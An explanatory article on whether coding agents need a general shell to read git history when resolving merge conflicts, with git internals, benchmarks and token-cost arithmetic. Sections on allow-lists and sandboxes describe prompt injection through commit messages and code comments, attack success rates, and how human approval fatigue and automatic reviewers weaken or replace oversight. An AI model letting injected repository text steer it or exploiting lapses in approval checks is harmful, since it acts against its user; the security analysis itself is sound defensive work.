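# Does a coding agent need a shell to read a repository? Read access, command allow-lists and the alternatives

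## How a coding agent reads a repository, and the two arguments about shell access

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read source files, edit them, run tests and report what it did. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The code they work on usually sits in a repository under git, a version-control program that keeps the successive states of a project and lets people develop several versions of it, or branches, in parallel. If someone tries to merge two branches that have changed the same lines, git reports a merge conflict, and whoever is doing the merge has to decide which lines to keep.

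The one resolving a merge conflict may now be a coding agent. Willison (2026), in *Changes to Using Git with coding agents*, describes giving agents this kind of job "surprisingly often" and says they untangle very convoluted conflicts by reasoning about what the new code was for. To do this, an agent has to read a good deal beyond the conflicting files. The simplest way to let it read is to give it a shell, a text interface that can start almost any program on a computer. People disagree about whether it needs that much freedom.

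### The model, the harness and the tool call

A language model only writes text. A separate program, the harness, runs the tools the model calls, such as those for opening files or running commands. It also assembles each request to the model and controls which actions the model may take without approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, based on a harness Joshi built and tests of ten others.

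*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this cycle. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder, and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with particular arguments. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The model requests a shell command that prints the README, the harness runs it, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt.

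Two features of this loop matter for shell access. First, whatever the agent reads stays in the prompt for later requests, at least until the harness condenses the conversation, and the prompt has a maximum length. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up all the space. An agent that can discard irrelevant lines before they reach the prompt uses less of it. Second, the model never runs anything itself, and its reply is, in Joshi's words, "a request, not a decision".

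A coding agent can read files with a dedicated file reader or a shell tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file reader takes a file path and returns the contents with line numbers, by default up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per call. A shell tool runs whatever command line the model gives it. When the model calls the file reader, the harness can identify the file from the path in the request. For a shell call, the harness has to determine the effect from the text of the command, which is written in what is effectively a small programming language. That language allows composition, which means joining commands with sequences, pipes, loops, variables or command substitution, so that one command's output can feed or become part of another.

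In practice, coding agents mix dedicated tools with shell commands. Claude Code's file reader does not open directories, so the agent lists them with a shell command. On macOS and Linux, the default setup also omits the dedicated search tools, so the agent searches through the shell too. If the user disables the shell, the harness restores the search tools.

### What git stores

The file reader opens files on disk, and most of what git holds is not on disk in that sense.

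Git's manual describes four kinds of stored object, three of which matter for reading code. A blob holds the contents of a file but not its name. A tree represents a directory and lists the name of each entry with the ID of its blob or, for a subdirectory, its tree. A commit records the state of the whole project at one moment by storing the ID of the top-level tree. It also records an author, a committer, a message and its parent commits. An ordinary commit has one parent, and a merge commit has two or more. Each ID is a cryptographic hash of the object's type and contents, so an object can never change after Git creates it. The same ID always retrieves the same contents, unless Git has deleted the object.

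A Git commit stores the state of the repository's files rather than a change to them, which is why Git's glossary advises against the word "changeset". If a commit alters 2 files in a repository of 1,000, Git writes 2 new blobs and points to the existing ones for the other 998. When somebody asks what the commit changed, Git works out the difference by comparing the commit with its parent.

Besides the stored objects, git uses two places for work in progress, the working tree and the index. The working tree is the set of ordinary files that editors and compilers open. Git fills it from stored objects when a user checks out a branch. The index, or staging area, is a flat list of paths with a blob ID for each, and git builds the next commit from it. During a conflict, the index can hold several numbered versions of the same path.

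A file on disk is only one version of many. If a parser has gone through forty distinct versions, git holds forty blobs, but the working tree has one copy, which may contain edits not yet added to git and so match none of the forty. A file reader can't open the other versions because they have no ordinary path. An agent has to retrieve them through git, for instance by object ID, as Pro Git demonstrates with successive versions of a small text file. With only a file reader, an agent sees the project as it stands now, on one branch. To see anything else, it needs a tool that can query git, and most harnesses already have the shell.

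### Allow-lists, approval requests, prompt injection and sandboxes

An allow-list is a set of rules naming the commands an agent may run without asking for approval. Claude Code has a built-in allow-list, which users can extend with their own rules. According to Anthropic, the built-in list covers common commands for listing, printing and searching files, as well as the read-only forms of git.

An approval request is a prompt the harness shows a person before a command runs. In Claude Code, the prompt displays the command, and the person can allow it once, allow it and skip future prompts for similar commands, or refuse it.

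Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it into actions its user did not ask for. It can appear in a code comment, a commit message or a web page, since all of these reach the model as text in the same prompt as the user's instructions.

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network hosts a process can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox on a user's own machine blocks network access and lets commands write only inside the current workspace.

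Prompt injection is the reason reading a repository is a security matter. Joshi counts project files among the inputs that a harness should treat as untrusted, because teammates, or whoever sent the repository, may have written them. A merge almost always brings in other people's work. How often an attack succeeds varies a lot with the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts worked against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic checks, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automatic review and 19.03% against the same model with full access. Anthropic commissioned the test. Part of it involved operating a web browser, so the percentages do not apply directly to an agent reading a repository.

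### The argument for broad access

Read-only shell access lets an agent run shell commands that are supposed to only read, without asking a person each time. In its broad form, the agent may use any reading command and combine these commands in any way. The case for it has four premises.

1. Resolving conflicts requires contents from several commits. The conflicted file on disk does not show what each side was trying to do, and since git stores states, the agent has to compare versions to find out.
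2. Nobody can list the reads in advance. What the agent finds in one file determines where it looks next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent as choosing each step from what it learned in the previous one, over chains of dozens of actions.
3. The agent must repeat these reads over many files and filter the results. A merge can touch hundreds of files, and printing all of them in full would fill the prompt with text that has nothing to do with the conflict.
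4. Only a general shell offers all of this. A fixed set of tools reflects what its designer foresaw, whereas a shell lets the agent put together a read that no designer thought of.

If all four hold, a narrower tool makes the agent slower or worse at the job, and sometimes unable to do it. The design of Codex fits this view, since its default tool for reading a file is the same shell tool that runs everything else. Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code, given a terminal, can do anything the user could do from the command line.

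### The argument for a tighter list

The opposing case has three premises.

1. Every added command or shell feature gives injected text more ways to cause harm. Security writers use the term attack surface for all the places where an attacker's input could do damage, and a shell has a large one.
2. A tighter list removes enough of those ways to matter. It need not remove all of them, but the remaining risk has to be clearly smaller than before.
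3. The interruptions cost less than the harm avoided. A tighter list sends more harmless commands to a person for approval, or refuses them, and the argument fails if that price is too high.

General security advice supports the first premise. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends avoiding open-ended extensions, such as one that runs shell commands. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android app developers, likewise prefers a tool with one specific function to one that can execute any shell command. Both documents cover applications built on language models in general, and neither considers what a coding agent would lose without a shell.

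On the second premise, Joshi proposes that a harness should run a command without asking only if it can interpret the command exactly as the shell will. One way to do this is to accept a small set of known forms and ask about everything else, including unfamiliar syntax. Joshi accepts that this means more approval requests for unusual but harmless commands, and admits that the author's own harness does not yet meet the standard.

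Frequent interruptions also make approval less effective, because a request protects nobody unless the person reads it, and people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the numbers in support of a product change. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report a similar pattern at OpenAI. Frustrated users switch to a mode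 with no enforced limits, write rules so broad that they allow almost anything, or approve commands they do not understand.

A defender of the tighter list can reply that this is an argument against asking people for approval, not against the list. A harness can refuse any command the rules don't allow, or send it to a second model for review. In the same study, Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and in current versions of Claude Code it reviews most actions by default, with no person involved. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of 10,000 actions, compared with 3 under an automatic reviewer. If such reviewers are good enough, escalating a command becomes much less of a burden. But a reviewer that reliably catches dangerous commands also makes a broad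 shell less dangerous, which supports the other side.

### Information, form and enforcement

Disputes about shell access often conflate three questions: what information the agent needs, what form its requests take, and who enforces the limits on its access.

An agent might need a configuration file as it stood at the merge base, the most recent common ancestor of the two commits being merged. That need comes from the task, whatever tools the harness offers. The agent could get the file by running a git command in a shell, or by calling a curated read tool, a function with fixed, typed parameters (here a commit and a path) that returns one kind of repository information without running a shell. Both return the same bytes. Someone can therefore accept that an agent must read widely across a project's history and still deny that it needs a shell to do so. A stricter command allow-list also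 need not hide any files from the agent.

Telling the model to read and never write does not enforce read-only access. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, while the harness's permission rules determine what it may do. Those rules work on the text of a command. A person or a classifier can judge the request in context, but may judge it badly. A sandbox limits what the running process can reach, regardless of the command's text. OpenAI keeps the sandbox and the approval policy as separate settings, so a user can have a strict sandbox with no approval requests, or frequent requests with no sandbox.

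The form of a request can also change what enforces the limits on it. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails. Moving a read from the shell to one of those tools makes the request easier to check but takes the read out of the sandbox.

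## What an agent must read to resolve a merge conflict

Git has already finished most of the merge before an agent is called. It uses a three-way merge, which compares three versions of each file: the one on the current branch ("ours"), the one on the incoming branch ("theirs"), and the one at the merge base. The base shows which side made a change. Suppose a line appears in our file but not in theirs. If the base contains the line, their side deleted it, and the merge should drop it. Otherwise, our side added it, and the merge should keep it.

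Git compares each side with the base. According to Git's manual, if only one side changed an area of the file, Git includes that change in the result unaltered. If both sides changed the same area, Git writes both versions into the working file between conflict markers (lines of repeated symbols).

Git also keeps a record of the unfinished merge. `HEAD` still points to the commit that was checked out before the merge, and `MERGE_HEAD` points to the tip of the incoming branch. Git puts the merged version of each cleanly merged file in the working tree and the index. According to Git's page on merging, the index holds up to three numbered versions of each conflicted file, called index stages: stage 1 is the base, stage 2 is ours and stage 3 is theirs.

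The first premise of the argument for broad access is that resolving a merge conflict requires contents from several commits. This is true almost by definition, but git has already put those contents in one place, and an agent can fetch them without knowing which commits they came from.

An agent that uses a pull request's file list to decide what to read will sometimes miss the files that matter to a merge conflict. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) tested 715 pairs of pull requests (proposals to merge a branch) that coding agents had opened. 167 pairs conflicted, and in 79 of those the two pull requests had no changed file in common. A pull request lists its changes relative to its own starting point. Merging two of them compares both with a common ancestor, the merge base, which may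 be older, so the comparison also picks up other work that either branch contains. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs on the common base, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They had chosen the sample to include extra pairs from different agents, so 79 in 167 is not a general rate.

### A merge with 12 conflicted files

For example, a web shop's developers merge a branch called `new-client` and get 12 conflicted files. Both branches edited 10 of them. The current branch edited the other 2, and the incoming branch deleted them. The index therefore holds three versions of each of the first 10 files and two versions of each of the other 2, for a total of 34 file versions.

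*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) replayed the merges of 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents and found conflicts in 29,609 of them (27.67%). The conflicting pull requests had a median of 2 conflicted files and a mean of 4.36, with about 11 separate places to resolve. The conflict rate ranged from 15.43% for GitHub's Copilot to 32.31% for Codex, and it rose steeply with the size of the change. The dataset covers only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, so the rate across all pull requests from agents is probably lower.

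The agent in the web shop first has to find out which files conflict. `git status` lists them, and `git ls-files -u` prints a line for each unmerged index entry with its mode, object ID, stage number and path. Here it prints 34 lines. Ten paths appear at stages 1, 2 and 3. The other two appear only at stages 1 and 2, which means the incoming branch deleted them.

It then opens `payments/charge.py`, one of the ten, and finds this:

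```
<<<<<<< HEAD
    send(order, timeout=60)
=======
    send(order, timeout_ms=30000)
>>>>>>> new-client
```

Our side waits 60 seconds and theirs waits 30,000 milliseconds, which is 30 seconds. The block doesn't show whether our side raised the limit or theirs lowered it. Git's diff3 marker style also prints the base's lines between the two sides. Here the base has `timeout=30`, so our side doubled the wait and their side changed the unit, and the merged line should be `send(order, timeout_ms=60000)`. Git's *Advanced Merging* shows how to redraw a single file's markers in this style or make it the default for future conflicts. With diff3 as the default, the agent could resolve this conflict with a plain file reader.

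The conflict markers cover only the lines where edits collided. Elsewhere in the file, the incoming branch may have changed how `send` reports an error, and git will have merged that change without marking it. To see everything one side did to a file, the agent runs `git diff` between stage 1 and that side's stage. It may need to ignore whitespace in that comparison. In one of Git's examples, a branch has converted a file's line endings, so every line counts as changed and the whole file conflicts. A diff that ignores whitespace shows that, apart from the line endings, the branch changed only one word.

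After editing the file, the agent can use `git diff` again to check what its resolution adds to or removes from either side. The options `--base`, `--ours` and `--theirs` compare the working file with each of the three stages. Without options, while conflicts remain, `git diff` shows only the unresolved parts, because git has already staged the rest.

When a comparison isn't enough, `git show` prints a whole version of a file. `git show :1:payments/charge.py` prints the base version, and replacing the 1 with 2 or 3 prints ours or theirs. `git show <commit>:payments/charge.py` prints the file as it was at that commit, and this form also works for files that aren't part of the conflict.

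`git ls-tree` lists the files that exist at a commit. An agent needs this list to trace renames, because commits don't record them, according to Git's early documentation. Git's README notes that a file moved without changes keeps the same blob, so an agent can identify the move by finding the same object ID under a new path. Git detects and handles many renames itself during a merge. The ones that reach an agent tend to be harder, such as when someone has split a file in three or rewritten it while moving it.

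Finally, `git log` lists commits with their messages, which are the closest thing a repository has to an explanation of why someone changed the code. The `--merge` option limits the list to commits on either side that touched a conflicted file. In Git's small example, this cuts the list from six commits to two. Adding `-p` also prints the changes.

### How one read leads to the next

The two deleted files show why an agent might need more than the 34 versions. One is `payments/retry.py`, which controls how many times the shop retries a failed payment. Our branch raised the limit from 3 attempts to 5, and the incoming branch deleted the file. Git leaves our edited version in the working tree with no conflict markers, so it looks like any other file to a tool that only reads files.

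Suppose our branch raises the limit on attempts in `payments/retry.py` from 3 to 5, and the incoming branch deletes the file. Keeping the file might leave two retry systems, and deleting it might lose the new limit. The agent runs `git log` on that path and finds a commit on the incoming branch with the message "Move retries into the HTTP client". It then runs `git ls-tree` on `MERGE_HEAD`, finds `net/client.py`, and prints it with `git show`. The file contains `max_retries = 2`. The old code counted all attempts, but the new code counts only retries after the first attempt, so 2 retries match the old limit of 3. To keep our side's change, the agent should delete `payments/retry.py` and set `max_retries` to 4 in `net/client.py`, even though that file had no conflict.

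If the commit message had been "Drop retries, the payment provider now handles them", the agent could have accepted the deletion after one read, or perhaps two if it checked the claim against the code. If the message had been "cleanup", the agent would have had to search. Nobody could have known to list `net/client.py` before the agent read the log.

A good part of the reading is nonetheless predictable, as the table shows.

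| What the agent asks | Command | What a program could fetch before the model starts |
|---|---|---|
| Which files conflict? | `git status`, `git ls-files -u` | The full answer |
| What did each side change? | `git diff` against the base | The changes to all 12 files |
| What did a version contain? | `git show` | The 34 versions, but not files like `net/client.py` |
| Did a file move, and what else exists at this commit? | `git ls-tree` | The listings for the base and both branch tips, but not for earlier commits |
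| Why did a side make its change? | `git log` | Commits that touched a conflicted file, but not those they lead to |

Ogenrwot and Businge's software did some of this across the whole dataset without using a model. After each failed merge, it listed the conflicted files with `git diff`, then used `git log` to find the last commit on each side that had touched each file. A harness could do the same and put the results in the agent's first prompt.

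The second premise, that nobody can list the reads in advance, is therefore true of the arguments but not of the operations. The agent learns which commits and paths it needs only as it works, but every step in the `retry.py` chain used a command from the table with a different commit or path filled in. An agent would probably also want to search the code at a given commit to find everything that calls a function. That would add `git grep` to the list of commands, which would still be short.

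### Whether reading more improves the resolution

An agent can follow a trail like this, but that doesn't show that doing so helps it resolve more conflicts correctly. A useful baseline is how well models do with almost no context.

*Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested models on 7,938 conflict hunks, each a single place where edits collided, from 1,439 GitHub repositories in 11 programming languages. The models saw all three versions of the conflicting lines and up to 20 lines of code before and after them, but could not open other files or read commit messages. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the developers had committed, ignoring comments and spacing. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 52.6% of hunks across all languages and 62.5% of those in Java.

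Some of these conflicts evidently need no history, but it is hard to say how many. The score is too low because code that does the same thing in a different way is marked wrong, and because the commercial models tested date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. But it is too high as a guide to conflicts in general, because Schesch and Ernst removed the large ones. They dropped any hunk with a version longer than 20 lines, and any whose resolution was longer than the three versions combined, since such a resolution probably contains new code. Reading other files seems most likely to help with these excluded conflicts. The developers' resolutions were also almost certainly in the models' training data, which may have raised the score.

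The prompt told the models to leave a conflict alone if the intent was unclear, but on Java, Gemini did so only 3.4% of the time and produced code that differed from the developers' in 34.1% of cases. Schesch and Ernst suggest counting a bad resolution as twice as harmful as a good one is useful. They write that every model then does more harm than good, but by their own figures Grok 4, from xAI, comes out slightly ahead. It left 42.4% of the Java conflicts alone, matched the developers' code in 39.7% and differed from it in 17.9%. A model that can see only 40 lines of surrounding code must guess or give up when those lines don't settle the matter, whereas an agent with access to the repository can look elsewhere in it.

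An agent often needs to find a reason to prefer one side. Subramanian and colleagues tested three mechanical rules on 1,469 hunks from conflicts between agents' pull requests: take the later side, take the earlier side, or keep both. For 76.2% of the hunks, at least one rule produced exactly the text that ended up in the repository. Always taking the later side worked for 49.6%. Fewer than a quarter of the hunks required new code. For the rest, the difficulty is knowing which rule to apply, and that may depend on why each side made its change.

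*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) tested newer models with somewhat more context. The conflicts came from ConflictBench, a collection of 180 merges from open-source Java projects. Each prompt contained the conflict, the smallest complete block of code around it, and an outline of the file with its imports and type declarations. The prompt included small files in full. The model could try again, up to four times, if its answer was not valid Java. It saw no other files and no history. On conflicts where the two sides' changes were truly incompatible, GPT-5.4 matched the developers' decision in 27 of 49 cases (55.1%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 29 of 47 (61.7%).

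A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged what counted as a match. Shen first calibrated it on 292 resolutions by older merge tools that people had already labelled good or bad. It accepted 117 of the 181 good ones (64.6% recall) and none of the 111 bad ones (100% precision). Shen therefore treats the match rates as a guaranteed minimum. That claim is slightly too strong, because the judge later accepted 4 of the 5 model resolutions that failed a mechanical check for valid Java. With 49 conflicts, chance alone could also move a rate by about 14 points in either direction.

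The two benchmarks used different conflicts, models and scoring, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of context. That requires testing the same model on the same conflicts with different amounts of surrounding code, as *Rover* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did.

Rover is a program that chooses the context before the model starts. It parses the changed files on both sides and builds a graph linking each function, variable and type to the places that use it, including those in other changed files. It marks the parts of the graph that either side changed. From there it searches outwards up to a set number of steps, *k*, and groups each conflict with the changed code it can reach. It then combines the groups from the two sides and gives the model the conflict with its group.

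In one of the paper's examples, two commits edited the same function in a network driver, one to improve its error handling and the other to add a setup step. Without further context, a model tended to keep one edit and discard the other. The two commits had also each added a field to the same data structure in another file, one for error states and one for performance monitoring. Those additions did not conflict, so the conflict markers did not show them. Given that code, the model identified the two edits as serving different purposes and kept both.

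Zhang and colleagues ran the main comparison on 8,284 merges in C, Java and Python, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. They scored each answer out of 100 by its similarity to the developers' resolution.

| Context given to the model | Character similarity | Lexical similarity | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 adjacent lines | 59.58 | 67.65 | 80.12 |
| 20 adjacent lines | 60.12 | 69.01 | 80.17 |
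| 50 adjacent lines | 59.97 | 68.73 | 79.57 |
| Rover, *k* = 1 | 67.12 | 75.16 | 88.06 |
| Rover, *k* = 4 | 68.11 | 76.23 | 88.01 |
| Rover, *k* = 10 | 65.79 | 74.40 | 87.22 |

Adding related code raised all three scores by 7 to 8 points, while adding more neighbouring lines made almost no difference. The relative gains were 13.29% on the character measure, 10.46% on the lexical measure and 9.79% on the semantic measure. (The paper's text attaches the first two percentages to the wrong measures.) Nearly all of the gain came at *k* = 1, from code one step away in the graph. Widening the search from 4 steps to 10 made the results worse. In one conflict from the Python interpreter's code, the wider search added about 300 lines, most of them irrelevant calls to the conflicting function, and the character score fell from 65.56 to 57.22.

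Similarity is only a proxy for correctness. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and accepted 78 of 100 high-scoring Rover resolutions, 59 of 100 mid-scoring ones and 2 of 100 low-scoring ones, so the scores loosely track quality. The benefit of Rover's context depended on the model. It raised the character similarity of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 82.22 to 86.05, but lowered that of Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 73.78 to 65.25, because Llama sometimes resolved the context instead of the conflict. On a second set of 343 conflicts from Linux and PHP, Qwen gained only about 2 points.

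Zhang and colleagues also use Rover to argue against letting agents explore. They object that an agent's reading varies from run to run and may miss something relevant, that agents cost a lot to run, and that when one fails, nobody can tell whether it lacked information or reasoned badly. These worries are reasonable, and the finding that irrelevant code lowers scores supports them somewhat, since an agent that reads widely will also read things it doesn't need. But the study did not test an agent, so it cannot show that Rover's selection beats an agent's. Rover also looks for links only among changed files, misses some kinds of dependency, such as those that run through exception handling, and never reads commit messages. Building its graph took 17 seconds on average and 15 minutes in an extreme case.

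On the second premise, Rover's results show that some of the reading is predictable. A program can follow links in the code to pick out beforehand some of the files that an agent would otherwise discover one at a time. The reason for a change is harder to compute this way. CodeRabbit, a commercial code-review service, leaves that to an agent, which reads files and runs git commands in a clone of the repository to work out what problem each branch was meant to solve. The agent may edit code outside the conflict if the resolution requires it, as in the `retry.py` case. CodeRabbit's description of the feature doesn't include a success rate or a comparison with a version that reads less.

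No study has isolated the effect of access to git history on how well models resolve conflicts. Merge-Bench and Shen's study withheld history from every model, and Rover varied how much current code the model saw but provided no history. A proper test would give one agent the same conflicts with and without `git log` and older versions. It would also have to include deleted files, because Shen's study excluded additions, deletions and renames, and a deleted file leaves no hunk for Merge-Bench to collect. The case for reading history is strongest for conflicts like `retry.py`, where the evidence is worked examples and the way developers resolve such conflicts themselves.

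## Whether the agent needs loops, pipes and a general shell

The third premise of the argument for broad access is that an agent must repeat its reads over many files, as in a merge with 12 conflicted files, and filter the results. In a shell, it does both through composition, which covers several features that save different things.

### What each kind of composition saves

A sequence runs commands one after another, as in `git status; git log --merge`. The harness returns both outputs together, which saves the agent a round trip (one request to the model and one reply).

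A pipe passes the output of one command to the next. In `git show :2:payments/charge.py | grep -n timeout`, git prints our side's version of the file and `grep` keeps only the lines containing "timeout", so the model doesn't receive the rest of the file.

A loop repeats a command for every item in a list. For a list of 34 items, the model writes the command once instead of 34 times and doesn't need a separate round trip for each item.

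A variable stores a value under a name. On its own, it only saves the agent from retyping something like a 40-character commit ID, but a loop needs a variable to hold the current item.

Command substitution runs one command and inserts its output into the text of another. `git show $(git merge-base HEAD MERGE_HEAD):settings.py` finds the merge base and prints `settings.py` as it was in that commit. Without it, the agent would need one call to get the commit ID and another to use it.

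Most of these features reduce the number of round trips. Reducing the amount of text returned requires a filter, which in a shell usually receives the output through a pipe.

### Four ways to read 34 file versions

In the web shop's merge, the index holds 34 versions of the conflicted files. If each version is 3,000 tokens long, reading them all in full returns 34 × 3,000 = 102,000 tokens, however the agent does it.

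The agent could make 34 separate reads, waiting for each result before asking for the next. It could also run one loop:

```
git ls-files -u | while read mode id stage path; do
    echo "== $path (stage $stage)"
    git cat-file blob "$id"
done
```

The first command lists the 34 index entries. The loop splits each entry into four variables, prints a heading, and then prints the stored file.

A single call that takes a list would do the same job. `git show` accepts several objects at once, so the agent can name all 34 versions in one command without a loop or pipe, although git prints them without headings between them. The agent could also put 34 read calls into one reply, and the harness could run them all and return the results together.

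Separate reads use the most input tokens because every request repeats the history so far. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates an agent's input tokens by adding up the tokens in all its requests. After the first read, the agent's next request includes 3,000 tokens of file text. After the second it includes 6,000, and after the 34th and last it includes 102,000. The total is 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 34) = 3,000 × 595 = 1,785,000 tokens.

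| Method | Tool calls | Round trips | File text returned | File text sent to the model, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reads | 34 | 34 | 102,000 | 1,785,000 |
| One shell loop | 1 | 1 | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| One call with a list of versions | 1 | 1 | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Parallel calls in one reply | 34 | 1 | 102,000 | 102,000 |

The last column exaggerates the difference in price, because providers charge less for text they processed in an earlier request. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal rate, the separate reads cost as much as 270,300 ordinary tokens, which is still more than two and a half times the cost of the other methods. With separate reads, the agent also has to wait for the model 33 more times.

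The parallel method works only if the model writes all 34 calls. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, recent Claude models put several calls in one reply by default when a request benefits from it, and independent read-only operations are usually safe to run at the same time. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) warns that a model may still make its calls one by one on some prompts, and suggests adding a tool whose only purpose is to wrap several calls to other tools.

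*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested how many parallel calls models can manage. It gave 14 models 32 tasks that each needed between 7 and 48 independent calls. Ten models made every call in every task. GPT-5 did worst, completing 71.9% of tasks, and began to leave out calls when a task needed more than 13. In a further test of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 was reliable up to 70 calls but completed none of the tasks that needed 100, while GPT-5.6 Sol still completed those. Most recent models should therefore be able to write 34 calls. The test tools only returned the arguments they received, so the study didn't measure how well a model handles 34 long files arriving at once.

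A script would save few tokens over writing out the calls. In the same tests, 30 parallel calls used 3,559 tokens and a script doing the same work used 3,380. At 48 calls, the figures were 5,097 and 3,535. For 34 reads, a script would save a few hundred tokens in a job that returns 102,000.

Output limits can even make the loop worse than parallel calls. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) found that Codex's shell tool cut off the output of a call at 40,154 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 10,000 tokens, or three of the 34 versions, so the loop above would lose around nine tenths of its output. Parallel calls that each read one version would stay under the limit, because it applies to each call separately.

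### What filtering saves

None of the one-turn methods reduces the 102,000 tokens of file text, which the harness sends again with every later request. If the agent needs 40 more requests to finish the merge, the repeats add up to 4,080,000 tokens.

Suppose the agent asks for what each side changed instead of whole files. It would get 22 sets of edits, two for each of the 10 files that both branches edited and one for each of the 2 that only our branch edited. At 300 tokens each, they come to 6,600 tokens, about 6% of the full text. Over 40 further requests, that is 264,000 tokens instead of about 4 million.

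A narrower question saves more tokens. If the agent only needs to see how each of the 34 versions calls `send`, and each version does so on five 20-token lines, the answer takes 34 × 5 × 20 = 3,400 tokens.

Git can do much of this filtering itself, without a pipe or a loop. `git diff HEAD...MERGE_HEAD` shows what the incoming branch has changed since the merge base, and swapping the two names shows what our branch has changed. Adding the 12 paths limits the output to the conflicted files. The first command would also print the 2 deleted files in full, another 6,000 tokens, unless the agent adds the option that omits the contents of deleted files. `git grep` searches one or more commits and returns only the matching lines.

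Git's own filters can select commits, paths, changes and lines, but they can't compare two results. For example, they can't find functions that the incoming branch deleted but our branch still calls. To find those, the model or a program has to process the output of several reads.

Filtering can also miss relevant text, because the agent has to choose the filter before seeing it. If the agent searches for `timeout`, it will miss the place where the incoming branch renamed the setting to `deadline`. Reading the whole file is sometimes better, and at 3,000 tokens per file, the agent can do that for the few files that matter most.

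### Programmatic tool calling

An agent can loop and filter without a shell through programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the harness's tools like ordinary functions.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how this works for Claude. The model writes Python code, which runs in a sandboxed container. The code pauses at each tool call until the application supplies the result. Only the program's final output reaches the model. In Anthropic's example, one script checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who went over budget. Checking them one at a time would take 20 round trips and put thousands of expense items in the prompt.

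OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a more restricted environment. The model writes JavaScript, and the program can't start other programs, connect to the network directly or use a general filesystem. It can reach the outside world only through tools that the developer has enabled. Those can include a shell, which would undo most of the restriction, but a developer could equally enable nothing except two tools for reading a repository. With two such tools, the search for `send` would look roughly like this:

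```
for path, stage in list_unmerged():
    for line in read_version(path, stage).splitlines():
        if "send(" in line:
            print(path, stage, line)
```

This program has a loop, variables and a filter, and it runs without starting a shell. It gives the model the same matching lines as the shell version would.

The savings depend on the task. Anthropic reports that on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without affecting accuracy. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two sequential calls per turn, programmatic calling raised costs by about 8% and left scores unchanged.

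Both companies recommend direct calls when the model has to think about each result before deciding what to do next. Merge conflicts require some reading of that kind and some that a program can batch. The 34 versions are a fixed list, so a program can loop over them. To follow the trail from `payments/retry.py` to `net/client.py`, the agent had to understand a commit message before it knew where to look, so neither a program nor a shell loop would have helped.

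This weakens the argument for broad access, which relies both on reads that nobody can list in advance and on reads that the agent must repeat over many files. These are mostly different reads, and loops are useful for the predictable ones.

Some linked reads fall in between, because a program can work out the next argument mechanically. For example, `git show $(git log -1 --format=%H MERGE_HEAD -- payments/retry.py)` finds the last commit on the incoming branch that touched the file, then prints that commit's message and changes. If the same commit also added the new retry setting to `net/client.py`, the agent has its answer in one call instead of three. A program that calls two read tools could also pass the commit hash from one to the other.

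### Needs that go beyond batching and filtering

A few questions about a merge do call for a more general program, as the last three rows of the table show.

| What the agent wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|
| What do the 34 versions contain? | A list of versions in one call, or parallel calls |
| What did each side change? | Git's own diff |
| Which lines call `send`? | `git grep`, or a loop with a text filter |
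| What else changed in the commit that deleted a file? | Two reads, with the first result passed to the second |
| Do two versions differ in anything except layout and the order of functions? | A parser for the programming language |
| What changed in a spreadsheet or another binary file? | A converter for that format |
| Does the merged code work? | A way to build the project and run its tests |

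Parsing and conversion are still forms of reading, but the agent doesn't have to write the parser or converter itself. A harness could offer one as a tool, much as Rover parses the changed files before the model starts. The shell's advantage is that the agent can put together an analysis nobody has built yet, such as a script for a file format used only in that project.

Running tests goes well beyond read access because it executes the project's code, including anything the incoming branch has added. Many agents need to run tests before they can trust a resolution. That is a reason to give them a controlled way to run tests, but not a reason to give them a general shell while they are reading.

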